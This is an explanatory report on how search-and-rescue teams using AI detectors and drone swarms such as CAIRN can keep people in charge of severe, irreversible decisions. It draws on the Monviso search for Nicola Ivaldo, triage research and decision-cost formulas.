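# Keeping people in charge of severe and irreversible decisions when AI flags targets in search and rescue

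## How an AI-assisted search works and where people decide

Search and rescue is the work of finding people who are lost, injured or in danger and getting them to safety. Police, fire brigades and volunteer mountain rescuers usually share it, and for most of its history they have searched by eye, on foot or from a helicopter. Now they can also use cheap drones. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes a team in Chaffee County, Colorado, that started using drones in 2018 only because a member bought some and donated them. A drone can reach ledges and gullies where a rescuer might fall, but it brings back far more pictures than a small team can easily look through.

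Some teams therefore run the pictures through a detector, an AI model that scans images, video or emergency calls and marks possible targets. An alert is a possible target that the system presents to a person. People then have to decide what to do about the alerts and about the ground where the detector marked nothing. Many of these decisions are easy to correct, because anyone can open a photograph a second time. Others are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo the harm from a wrong decision in the time that remains. The clearest example is calling off the search for someone who is still alive. Anyone who sets up such an operation has to work out which decisions must stay with people and whether those people really control them.

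The search for Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon who disappeared in the Italian Alps in September 2024, included nearly every step of an AI-assisted search.

### From the call to the flight

Ivaldo went out alone on Saturday 14 September. According to Il Piccolo's *Ricerca senza esito del dottor Nicola Ivaldo, disperso in Val Varaita* (2024), his family and friends were used to his solitary trips and did not know where he was going. Nobody raised the alarm until he missed his appointments on Monday, so no one could decide to open a search for the first two days.

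Rescuers next had to decide where to look. They had found his car at Castello di Pontechianale and had a rough phone signal. According to El Litoral's *Como un píxel rojo en la nieve*, these clues pointed to two peaks, Monviso (3,841 metres) and Visolotto (3,348 metres), in an area with hundreds of kilometres of paths and climbing routes. That autumn, they searched the north and west faces of Monviso with helicopters, dogs and drones but found no trace of him.

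Who draws the search area depends on the country and often on the province. The person in charge, usually called the search coordinator, assigns teams and decides when the search ends, but one person does not always hold all of that authority. In the province where Ivaldo vanished, the Prefettura di Cuneo's *Piano provinciale per la ricerca delle persone scomparse* (2023) divides it among several bodies, so a single decision can involve several of them before anyone launches a drone. The police force that first takes the report directs the search. In the mountains, the fire brigade coordinates the work on the ground, with support from the alpine rescue corps and the mountain rescue branch of the finance police. If the case is complicated, the prefecture (the national government's office in the province) can take over general coordination and set up a forward command post. The post marks out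 the search area, divides it into zones and gives each team its zone and maps. The plan treats cases of lost climbers separately when the search area is already clear, so it may not have governed Ivaldo's case.

Every later step depends on this choice of area, because a detector cannot flag what nobody has photographed. When the search resumed in July 2025, the team chose 183 hectares of Monviso's north face, which is steep and has hanging glaciers. People made this choice in both accounts of the search, though the accounts differ on what guided them. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that phone data had pointed to the area. Infobae's *Así ayuda la IA a ayudar a encontrar personas desaparecidas mediante fotos* (2026) reports that Saverio Isola, one of the drone pilots, emphasized the earlier fieldwork and the study of likely routes.

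On 29 July a helicopter set Isola and a second pilot down high on the mountain. Their two drones took more than 2,600 high-resolution photographs in five hours. People also have to decide whether to fly at all, because drones are of little use over forest or dense vegetation, or when visibility is poor.

### From photographs to alerts

The software then searched the photographs pixel by pixel for patches whose colour or texture did not fit the surroundings, and it raised dozens of alerts. Italy's alpine rescue corps, the CNSAS, had spent about a year and a half improving the software to recognise colours and shapes. According to ExplorersWeb, the analysis took a single afternoon.

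Knutsson (2025), writing for Fox News, estimates that people would have needed weeks or even months to review the photographs, while Infobae gives an estimate of days. The higher figure is hard to believe, since a single reviewer who took a month would be getting through fewer than ninety photographs a day. A full review by eye was probably possible on Monviso, though slow and miserable, and a few months earlier or later would have made no difference to Ivaldo. When the missing person is alive, the same review may well be impossible, because it has to finish while he can still survive. The reviewers tire, they are often the same few people whom the coordinator needs for flying and climbing, and each new flight adds more photographs. Skimming faster is a poor solution because a helmet or a sleeve may fill only a few pixels of a large picture.

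Most of the alerts on Monviso were false alarms, meaning there was no target. Isola said the software could react to a bit of plastic rubbish or a stone of an unusual colour. If one alert out of "dozens" was real, precision (the share of alerts that are real targets) was about four per cent at best. That is low, but it was good enough here because a few people can check a few dozen marked spots in a short time.

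Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags. If Ivaldo's red helmet is counted as the only target, recall on Monviso was 100 per cent, but a buyer of such software can learn almost nothing from a figure based on one object. Nobody has said whether the photographs also showed misses, which are real targets that produce no alert, such as a glove or a rucksack. El Litoral reported that Ivaldo was wearing black and that snow partly covered his body. The detector picked out the helmet, even in shadow. If the helmet had been grey, the same flight might have photographed him without producing an alert.

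A team learns the detector's precision during ordinary work, because someone checks the alerts and finds out what they were. Measuring recall requires testing the detector on pictures in which the targets' locations are already known, because a missed target produces no alert to check.

### From an alert to a team on the mountain

The rescuers narrowed dozens of alerts down to three places, one of which contained a red object that turned out to be a helmet. This was an important decision, though it may not have felt like one. If they had dismissed the helmet as another piece of rubbish, they would not have found Ivaldo, even though the detector had flagged it.

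Before sending anyone to the red object, the team sent a drone back the next day for a second look. Its pictures showed a helmet, which justified sending people into the Perotti Canal, a steep and narrow gully at about 3,150 metres (Infobae has 3,250). The team confirmed the find by 31 July, and a helicopter recovered the body within three days in fog and bad weather. A second drone flight uses some battery and perhaps an hour, so the team loses little if the object is plastic, but a helicopter crew in that gully is in real danger whatever the object is.

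Engineers use two terms for people's role in such a chain. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Monviso worked this way. The software produced a list, and nothing flew towards the red object until someone chose to send it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. On Monviso, this would have meant a drone taking off towards each marked spot on its own while Isola watched a screen, ready to stop it. That might be sensible for an unmanned flight over an empty rock face, but few people would want it for the helicopter.

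Both terms describe what happens after an alert, so an operation can put a human in the loop for every alert and still leave the photographs that produced none to the software. Somebody chose the software and its settings, including the alert threshold (the confidence score above which a detector raises an alert). The software then sorted more than 2,600 pictures into those with marks and those without, and no person approved the unmarked ones. Unless someone looks through them anyway, and the press accounts mention no such review, the detector's sorting in practice determines that nobody will look in the places they show.

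### When the search finds nothing

The July flight ended in a find, so nobody had to decide what the other pictures meant. If the alerts had all been stones and litter, the coordinator would have had to decide whether those 183 hectares now counted as searched. If they did, the next flight would go elsewhere and the north face would drop down the list, perhaps for good. Software can colour in a map as the drone flies, but the colour only shows where the camera pointed. However tempting it is to rely on the map, a person still has to judge how likely it is that the camera and the detector together would have found someone lying there.

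The last decision is when to stop searching. Accounts of the autumn 2024 search do not quite agree on how long it lasted. ExplorersWeb reports that it ran from 17 September to 9 October, while Infobae reports almost a week of work before the first snow halted it. The snow came early in either case, since AINEVA, the association of Italy's regional avalanche services, dates the season's first falls in the Piedmont mountains to 18 and 19 September, the second and third days of the search. Perhaps the main effort lasted a week and the formal end came later.

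Cuneo's plan separates suspending a search from closing it. The bodies involved agree on either step together, under the prefecture. They may suspend a search when bad weather, poor visibility or unstable ground puts rescuers at risk, and they resume as soon as those conditions pass. They may close it only when they have found the person or an identified body, have good evidence that the person has chosen to stay missing, or have firm grounds for concluding that finding them is objectively impossible. Where there may have been a crime, a judicial authority can also suspend or close the search. An absence of alerts is not among the plan's grounds for either step, but it could still influence the decision, because people who believe that a drone has covered an area will more easily believe that nobody is there.

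The break in the search on Monviso lasted until the following summer. AINEVA records that the last of the snow at a weather station at 3,325 metres on the mountain had melted by 28 June, a month before the successful flight. Drones had also searched in September 2024 and found nothing. By July 2025 the snow had largely gone, the team had narrowed the search area, and the pilots had several uninterrupted hours over it. The software made a large set of photographs usable within a day, which is a real gain, but nobody can tell from this one case how much the software contributed to the success, despite headlines crediting AI with solving the mystery.

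### Two ways to cause grave harm

A flagging system can do serious damage by leading people to act on a wrong alert, which researchers call a commission error. If the red object had been a plastic bag, a team that skipped the second drone flight would have sent people under hanging glaciers to retrieve it. Those people would also have been unavailable for anything else, which may be the greater harm when there is one helicopter and a living casualty in the next valley.

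The other danger is that people trust the absence of an alert. The detector misses the person in a photograph, so nobody opens it, the coordinator marks the zone as searched, and the teams move on. This is an omission error, in which someone fails to notice something because the system did not flag it. Automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, contributes to both kinds of error.

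Searchers usually discover that an alert was wrong as soon as a drone or rescuer arrives and finds a stone. When a search misses a person, nothing comparable reveals the error, and each later decision that relies on the empty result makes it less likely that anyone will go back. Checking alerts more carefully doesn't help with missed people, because there is no alert to check.

Ivaldo had been missing for ten months by July 2025, so a miss would have been painful for his family but would not have killed anyone. More was at stake in a Polish search in 2021, after a 65-year-old man disappeared in the Beskid Niski, a low mountain range in the south-east of the country. Rescuers ran 782 aerial photographs, less than a third of the number from Monviso, through SARUAV, search software developed with the University of Wrocław. The analysis took four hours, according to Infobae, and rescuers reached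 the man alive.

SARUAV later also helped to find a body in the Austrian Alps. Tomasz Niedzielski, who leads the team behind it in Wrocław, warns that such software works better in open terrain, where there is less to confuse the algorithm. News stories are a poor guide to how often it fails, because they cover the searches in which somebody was found. If the Polish software had raised no alert on the one photograph that mattered, the rescuers would have had 782 pictures, an empty list of alerts and no prompt to look again while the man still lay outside.

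## Sorting decisions by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be

A team that plans to use a detector should list every decision in its searches before the first flight and decide for each one what the software may do and what a person must do. Nobody has time for this once a search is under way, and by then whoever installed the software will have settled part of it by leaving the default settings unchanged.

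The list has to include choices that people don't think of as decisions, such as where to set the alert threshold on Monviso. One way to find them is to follow a single photograph from the camera to the end of the search and write down every point where people could stop looking at it.

### Rating each decision

The team then rates each decision for severity, the worst harm that a mistake could plausibly cause. Each decision needs two ratings, one for acting wrongly and one for wrongly doing nothing, because these mistakes seldom do equal harm. A wasted drone flight uses some battery, but a casualty may die if everyone ignores them.

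Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely. There must be a full record of how things stood before, whoever wants to undo the action must be able to do it without anyone else's help, and no outside party may have seen the change or acted on it. They wrote about software agents that alter files and databases, but the conditions also apply quite well to a search. Suppose a coordinator marks a zone as searched and changes her mind an hour later. The map software keeps the old version and she can restore it with a click, so the first two conditions hold. The third fails because the teams have already left for the next zone. Sending them back is compensation, which repairs some of the damage but can't recover the lost hour of daylight. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a mistake may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so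 a decision that rates well for reversibility still needs a separate rating for severity.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automating software security, makes reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility only helps if someone notices the error. A team could go back to a photograph it skipped because the AI raised no alert, but in most searches nobody will. A team should therefore count a decision as reversible only if someone would probably discover the mistake in time to correct it. Human approval doesn't change the rating, because a crew under hanging ice is in the same danger whether a coordinator or a program sent it there. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it.

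*Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If a drone can hover for six minutes and the operator needs one minute to examine the picture, the ratio is six. If the ratio is below one, nobody can review and approve each action in time.

The remaining rating is for what a person knows that the system does not. Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, held focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia. The officers divided missing people with dementia into "hiders", who end up behind houses or in small rooms, and "walkers", who keep to the pavement. They made a ranked list of places that the missing person often visits or talks about. They had also learned to be wary of colours in witness descriptions, since witnesses mix up green and blue, or purple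 and red. Software that looks for a purple jacket may therefore rely on a detail that an experienced officer would doubt. A person's approval is worth some delay when they know things like this, but it adds much less when they see the same blurred pixels as the software and know nothing more.

Together, the severity and reversibility ratings suggest how to divide decisions between the system and a person. If a mistake would be mild and someone would catch and correct it, the system can act while a person watches. If a mistake could kill someone and nobody could undo it, a person should decide. In cases between these, the system can propose an action for a person to approve, as long as there is time.

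The same dozen decisions come up in every search, so it is safer for people to sort them in advance than to leave the sorting to the system. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a pattern in which software agents identify the morally weighty decisions, pass those to people and handle the rest themselves. People can change the division at any time, and the agents have to explain it. This saves work, but a decision that the software wrongly classes as routine may be carried out before anyone objects.

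### How far to automate each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a machine can take over into four stages. The first is acquiring information, which in a search means flying the drone and taking photographs. The second is analysing that information, which is the detector's job. The third is deciding what to do, such as which alert to check and whom to send, and the fourth is carrying out the decision.

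A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The model uses a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. These two levels roughly correspond to a human on the loop. At level 10 the computer acts with no human involvement. The Monviso search used a high degree of automation in the second stage and almost none in the third and fourth.

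That combination roughly matches the model's guidance for dangerous work, which is to automate the first two stages heavily if the technology is reliable, but to be more careful about automating decisions and actions when errors have serious consequences. A wrong mark on a photograph harms nobody until someone acts on it, and a person still has a chance to catch it first. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation tended to make people perform worse when it failed. This was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

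Misses are an important exception because no one at the later stages sees them. Heavily automating the analysis is therefore safe only to the extent that the team has tested recall and kept the unmarked photographs available for people to check.

Specialists also dispute how well such models describe real work. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often don't match real-life observations. A search coordinator dealing with radio calls, weather and an anxious family works in quite different conditions from a volunteer in a laboratory study. The four stages help a team make sure it has thought about each kind of work, but they are much less reliable for predicting how well a particular crew will perform.

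### When an alert is worth acting on

A rescuer can act on an alert or ignore it, and either choice can be wrong. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, Cf the cost of acting on a false alarm, and Cm the cost of ignoring a real target. Acting is a mistake only if the alert is false, so its average cost is (1 − p) × Cf. Ignoring is a mistake only if the target is real, so its average cost is p × Cm. Acting is the better choice when

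(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm

Adding p × Cf to both sides gives Cf < p × (Cf + Cm), so the team should act when

**p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a life in euros.

If a team judges that ignoring a real casualty is 999 times as bad as wasting a short flight, the threshold for sending a drone to take a second look at a marked spot is 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1 per cent. At that precision, a thousand alerts would include one real casualty on average, and the 999 wasted flights would together be as bad as ignoring it. The precision on Monviso was about four per cent at best, well above this threshold, so every alert there was worth another look if the drones had the battery for it.

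Now suppose the next step is to send a team over dangerous ground, and the team judges missing a real target to be nine times as bad as making a wasted trip. The threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, so an alert with a four per cent chance of being right no longer justifies the trip. It makes sense to take a second look at the alert before anyone climbs, since this takes little effort and can raise or lower the four per cent. Suppose the second look shows something like a helmet for 90 per cent of real targets and 5 per cent of false alarms. Out of 1,000 alerts, 40 would be real and 36 of those would pass the second look, along with 48 of the 960 false ones. An alert that passes then has a 36 in 84 chance of being right, about 43 per cent, which is enough to send the team. These numbers are invented, but the rescuers on Monviso followed this sequence.

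Of the 916 alerts that fail the second look, four are real. Each failed alert has about a 0.4 per cent chance of being right, still above the threshold for a drone flight, so under the rule the drone should take a third look from another angle. A team with one drone and forty unchecked alerts would be foolish to do this immediately, because the flight would keep the drone from other work, and that loss grows as the battery runs down.

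The relative weights of a pointless trip and a missed casualty also change between searches. On Monviso, where there was no life left to save, a team might have weighted them 1 to 1, which would have raised the threshold for sending people into the gully to 50 per cent. A coordinator who sends a team on a weak alert has already weighed the rescuers' safety against the chance of finding the casualty, though some coordinators will reasonably object to weighing safety this way. Writing down "1 to 9" at least lets the team leader say that nine pointless trips over that ground are too many for one casualty.

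The value p is the chance that this alert, in these conditions, marks a real target. A detector's confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance only if testing has shown that about 90 per cent of alerts with that score are real.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents in general, which requires them to be more confident before taking more severe actions alone. The cost rule gives the same result when Cf rises. But when Cm rises, the threshold falls, so a team that considered only the danger of acting would be too slow to reach someone who was still alive. The paper's more useful idea is that people can approve rules in advance instead of approving every action. For example, a coordinator could decide before take-off that a drone may leave its route for up to three minutes inside a marked area but needs permission for anything longer.

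### Eight decisions and who should make them

The table applies the ratings to a countryside or mountain search. It also includes triage and evacuation because the same teams often face them. "On the loop" and "in the loop" have their usual meanings. "Person decides" is stricter because software may supply information but does not propose a decision for someone to accept.

| Decision | Worst likely mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | What a person may know | Recommended role |
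|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look at an alert | A few minutes of flight wasted | Yes | Minutes | Whether a team left the object there | On the loop, within limits set beforehand |
| Moving a drone to another zone | The drone leaves the zone where the person is | Mostly, if someone records the gap | Minutes | Where other teams and aircraft are | On the loop for short moves, in the loop for long ones |
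| Changing search strategy | Most teams spend hours in the wrong place | Only in part | Often tens of minutes | The person's habits, how reliable a witness is | In the loop: software proposes, the search coordinator approves |
| Entering dangerous ground | A rescuer dies | No | Varies | Snow, loose rock, the crew's skill and fatigue | Person decides, and the team leader can refuse |
| Casualty triage | A dying patient waits too long | Only until the patient gets worse | Seconds to minutes | Examination findings, what help is near | Person decides, with software measurements as an aid |
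| Ordering an evacuation | People stay in danger, or come to harm on the way out | No | Minutes to hours | Blocked roads, residents who cannot walk | Person decides |
| Marking an area searched | Nobody goes back to where the person lies | On the map, but seldom in practice | Usually hours | Ground that the camera could not see | Person decides; software only records coverage |
| Ending the search | The teams abandon someone who is alive | No | Hours or days | Survival chances, new witnesses, gaps in the search | The responsible people decide together |

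Teams are most likely to get the seventh row wrong, because colouring in a map looks like clerical work. But marking an area automatically can settle part of an irreversible decision long before anyone discusses it. Someone who knows about the trees, shadows and light should judge how good the coverage was, and an area should never be marked "searched" just because there were no alerts.

Evacuating needlessly and evacuating too late can both do grave harm. A false alarm clogs roads, and a frail hospital patient may die during the move, while waiting for certainty can trap everyone in a valley. The cost rule often favours acting early, but Cf is hard to estimate without local knowledge, which is a good reason for an official to make the decision. Entering dangerous ground is different because the coordinator can consult the people at risk. A team leader standing below the slope can see things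 that neither the software nor the coordinator can.

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their sessions that ground robots should take over repetitive work under light supervision, such as patrolling pavements and the water's edge or rescanning likely areas. Officers would still interview families, coordinate units, negotiate access and deal with the community. Software should give them leads to check rather than conclusions, and make each lead easy to dismiss. One officer from a stretched department said that even small reductions in workload mattered. Practitioners disagree most about the drones.

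In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) draw on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services. They report that practitioners also wanted drones that can carry on without constant attention, but not a black box that they could neither understand nor override. In their prototype, an operator previews and confirms every drone action. That seems right for a long move but is probably too strict for a two-minute detour, since a mistake would do almost no harm and an operator with six drones could spend the whole search confirming actions. Both groups of researchers worked with prospective users, but neither measured whether its arrangement finds people sooner.

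### The CAIRN drone swarm

CAIRN divides the approvals differently. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues designed it at the University of Notre Dame to let search drones change their plans as they find clues (*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, 2025). A statistical model assigns a probability to each of five search strategies (region, waterways, trail, shelter and contour), based on the terrain, the weather and how people like the missing person usually behave.

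When a drone's camera picks out an object, a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, describes it, judges whether it is relevant and suggests what to do. CAIRN converts grades of high, medium and low to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, then averages the grades for relevance and confidence to get the clue's strength. It multiplies the favoured strategy's probability by one plus that strength, then rescales the probabilities of all five strategies to total 100 per cent. A strategy's probability falls if the drones have covered much of its area, perhaps 60 per cent, and found nothing.

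Five guardrails then limit what the drones may do. The most unusual one uses belief entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the search strategies. In the low-entropy example, Region Search has 65 per cent, Waterways 12, Trail 10, Shelter 8 and Contour 5. The entropy is about 1.6 bits, against a maximum of 2.3 for five equally likely strategies. Drones may act within Region Search or switch to it without human approval, but they need approval to switch to any other strategy.

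In the high-entropy example, the strategies have probabilities of 23, 22, 22, 21 and 12 per cent, which gives an entropy close to the maximum. Drones may then switch between any strategies with probabilities near the highest, and only have to notify the operator. They still need permission to switch to Contour Search, at 12 per cent.

The second guardrail compares the resources a detour would use with what it might reveal. If a blurry red object in a tree might be a missing child's hat and a look takes two minutes, the drone goes to check. If the detour would use too many resources for what it might reveal, the drone stores the picture and location in a queue, and a person or the swarm's central planner can approve the detour later.

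For the third, separate language-model agents advocate for safety, ethics and regulation, each working from published standards. If a drone would have to cross protected airspace to reach a capsized boat, the regulatory agent might object while the ethics agent argues that a life is at stake. When they can't agree, the plan goes to the operator. The fourth is a safety envelope of hard limits on altitude, distance, forbidden areas and battery reserve, which the language model cannot override. Finally, people approve uncertain, costly or ethically difficult actions beforehand and watch the rest on a screen, where they can step in.

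Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with seven missing-person profiles, 20 clues and three real locations. In one run, seven drones looked for a girl near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. They found her doll, dismissed a pair of spectacles, and checked a red object in a tree that turned out to be irrelevant. A red hat by the shore then made Waterways Search more likely, but still not more likely than Region Search, so an operator had to confirm the switch. A drone found the girl beside the lake soon afterwards.

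The researchers set many of the probabilities and update factors themselves, and placed the relevant clues along routes the missing person might plausibly have taken. The run shows that the parts work together as intended, but not that the drones would find more people than a simple grid search, a comparison the researchers left for later. Their own example of the language model's reasoning is a little worrying. Given a picture of a blue bicycle and told that the missing cyclist rode a red one, the model labelled the bicycle relevant in one answer and irrelevant in another. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, reviewed 51 studies and stressed the need for rigorous evaluation in real conditions, which this system also needs.

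Another problem with the entropy rule is that it responds to how far an action departs from the current plan, not to how much harm the action could do. In the 65 per cent example, the strongest possible clue for the lake would raise Waterways from 12 to about 20 per cent and lower Region Search to about 59. A drone would still need approval to switch to the lake, even if the switch would take one drone away for only ten minutes and a child may be in the water. When the probabilities are nearly level, however, the whole swarm could abandon the trails for the lake and the operator would only get a notice.

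In the rule's defence, it is only one of five guardrails, and a coordinator has good reason to want a say when drones leave a plan that everyone else is following. The cost check and the advocates might also stop the swarm from moving all at once. But the cost check, as its designers describe it, compares the time a task takes with its likely value, and doesn't obviously account for the harm from leaving an area half-searched. A team adopting CAIRN could keep using entropy to trigger notices, but decide whether a move needs approval by how many drones would move, for how long, and what ground they would leave uncovered.

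### Delegating triage

Triage means deciding which casualties get help first, and giving someone too high or too low a priority can cause harm. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* describes how treating people with minor injuries too urgently uses up resources and can delay care for others, while the opposite error gives someone with a life-threatening injury too low a priority. A medic can reassess a patient and change their priority, so the decision is reversible for a while, but nobody knows exactly how long.

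In a programme called In the Moment, DARPA, the US military's research agency, has studied whether medics would hand such decisions to AI. The programme focuses on hard cases in which experts disagree and there may be no right answer. For this programme, Turek (2024) of DARPA defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The researchers measure how a person makes these decisions, then adjust an AI to decide in a similar way, which they call alignment.

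*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical participants, most of them combat medics. The study measured four tendencies: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and leaving current patients to search for more. Participants trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own, though the link was weak (correlations of 0.22 and 0.23). When they had to choose between an aligned AI and an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

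Both options behind the 85 per cent figure were AI, so it isn't evidence of support for handing over triage. It doesn't measure how many medics would rather have made the decision themselves or left it to a colleague. According to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, the programme planned to have triage professionals judge decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, an unadjusted one or a person. The delegation result from McVay and colleagues doesn't include a human comparison, and it doesn't show whether more patients would survive.

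British military researchers used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, participants reviewed a supposed medic's choices and learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. Dstl had not released its analysis when it described the trials in March 2026. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a company that works on the programme, presents the first phase as a success. It says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with a "human off the loop", meaning that nobody supervises the decision. The published evidence doesn't justify unsupervised delegation in a civilian rescue.

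One argument for more automation is that algorithms may be less biased than people. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants mentioned freedom from bias more often when describing algorithms than when describing human decision-makers. That finding is about people's beliefs, though, and an aligned triage AI may be designed to copy human biases. If a medic tends to treat soldiers from her own unit first, an AI aligned to her will too. The same kind of favoritism would be hard to defend to families after a train crash.

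*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a more modest role for drones in the British ATRACT project. They are meant to find wounded soldiers with thermal and ordinary cameras and collect their vital signs, so that medics can decide more quickly whom to treat first. A mountain rescue team could divide the work the same way. A drone might report that one climber is moving and another is not, and the medic would still choose whom to reach first, or whether to leave both for now and look for a third.

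## When there is little time to ask a person

Asking a person to decide only works if they can answer in time to act on the decision. A medic standing beside two injured climbers can choose between them in seconds. A coordinator who is on the radio when an alert arrives may need ten minutes, and someone buried in snow may not survive that long. Before the search, a team can estimate how long each decision can wait.

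### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose the system could act at once and would be wrong with probability e0. If it asks a person first, the chance of an error falls to e1, but the answer takes t minutes and each minute of delay costs h. Let L be the loss from an error. Acting at once then costs e0 × L on average, while asking costs e1 × L for the errors that remain, plus h × t for the delay. Asking is better when

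e1 × L + h × t < e0 × L

Subtracting e1 × L from both sides gives

**(e0 − e1) × L > h × t**

The left side of the test is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the harm that builds up during the wait. The rule for acting on an alert compares the harms of two mistakes, and this test also counts the harm of waiting to find out more.

If a check cuts the error rate from 0.30 to 0.10 and L is 1, it prevents a loss of 0.20. The break-even point is 20 minutes at h = 0.01 and 2 minutes at h = 0.10, and any quicker check is worthwhile. The time t is measured from when the alert appears, so it includes the time someone takes to notice it. The error rate e1 has to be that of a person in a hurry, using the information on the screen. If that person does no better than the software, e1 equals e0 and even a ten-second check is not worthwhile.

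Survival figures can replace the invented values of h. *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Larsen et al., 1993) estimated a 67 per cent chance of survival at the moment of collapse, falling by 5.5 percentage points a minute without treatment. An error can at most remove the patient's remaining chance of survival, so L is 0.67 and h is 0.055. With the same error rates as before, the break-even delay is about two and a half minutes. An alert from software that flags suspected arrests during emergency calls could wait that long in a queue.

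In avalanche burials, the chance of survival does not fall at a steady rate. Falk, Brugger and Adler-Kastner (1994) found in *Avalanche survival chances* that survival among buried skiers was 92 per cent at 15 minutes but only 30 per cent at 35. Survival therefore falls by about 3 points a minute over that period, which gives a break-even of roughly six minutes for a check that starts at minute 15. A ten-minute check that starts at minute 5 lowers survival by only about 5 points, because the curve is still nearly flat. When h changes this quickly, the team should read the loss off the survival curve instead of multiplying. Rauch and colleagues (2024) put the start of the steep fall nearer ten minutes in *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, so a rescue team should not rely on having the full fifteen.

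Exposure usually kills more slowly, and its rate varies, because a wet person in wind cools far faster than a dry one in a sleeping bag. *Search Is a Time-Critical Event* (Adams and colleagues, 2007) found that rescuers in Oregon had located about 99 per cent of survivors within 51 hours. Spreading the loss of one life evenly over those 51 hours gives an h of about 0.0003 a minute and a break-even of around ten hours. The estimate is crude, because the 51 hours partly reflect how quickly rescuers found people. But it would have to be wrong by an enormous margin before five minutes spent looking at a photograph became too long for a lost hiker in mild weather.

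The coordinator can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and a human check by starting the harmless part of the response at once. If a helicopter crew needs eight minutes to get ready, someone can examine the picture during that time without delaying the crew.

### What happens when nobody answers

The test assumes that someone answers. Suppose an answer takes two minutes, each minute of delay adds a loss of h = 0.05, and the system acts alone if it has heard nothing after five minutes. If someone always answers, asking prevents a loss of 0.20 and the delay adds 0.10. If someone answers only half the time, asking prevents a loss of 0.10 and the delay adds an average of 0.175, because half the alerts wait the full five minutes without an answer. Cutting the limit to two minutes would reduce the loss from delay to 0.10, equal to the loss that asking prevents.

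So the team has to decide what silence means. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | When that default is safer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Nothing happens | A wrong action would do more harm than waiting | Sending a crew into an icy gully |
| Veto within a time limit | The action goes ahead | Waiting would do more harm, and a wrong action would do little | A drone leaving its route for a closer look |
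| Approval in advance, within set bounds | The action goes ahead inside the bounds, and the system holds at the edge | The same situation recurs and someone can describe it beforehand | Detours of up to three minutes |
| Automatic action | The system asks nobody | No person could answer in time, and tests have measured how often the system errs | A drone landing before its battery dies |

Requiring approval is the cautious choice for the gully, but when a person's heart has stopped, an unanswered request has the same effect as deciding to do nothing. An unanswered request about a living casualty should therefore go to a second person quickly, well before any default applies.

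An operator who doesn't veto a plan may have looked at it and agreed, but may also be dealing with another drone or may never have received the message because a ridge blocked the signal. The time allowed for a veto should start only when the operator's device confirms that the request is on the screen. Even then, silence is weak evidence of consent, so a team should rely on a veto only for actions it would accept with nobody watching.

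Approval in advance is often the best of the four for a small team, because the operator knows from the bounds which interruptions to expect. But people set the bounds before the search, and conditions may differ from what they imagined. A three-minute detour is harmless in daylight with six drones, but with one drone and fading light it may use up the last useful flight.

### Machines that people allow to act

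Defibrillators can be semi-automatic or fully automatic. A semi-automatic one analyses the heart rhythm, charges itself and prompts the rescuer to press a button. If nobody presses it, the patient gets no shock. A fully automatic one warns everyone to stand clear and then delivers the shock itself.

The button is useful because the rescuer can see whether somebody is still touching the patient, which the device may not detect. It adds little as a second opinion on the diagnosis, since most bystanders can't read a heart trace. Pressing it takes a few seconds, and at 5.5 points a minute, a three-second delay loses about a quarter of a point.

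The device also has one narrow task, and its makers can measure its error rate. *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation* (Kerber and colleagues, 1997) recommended that a device recognise more than 90 per cent of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop, and withhold a shock from more than 99 per cent of normal rhythms. A shock can't be undone, but someone in ventricular fibrillation will almost certainly die without one. Acting is therefore clearly better than waiting, which makes the automatic version acceptable.

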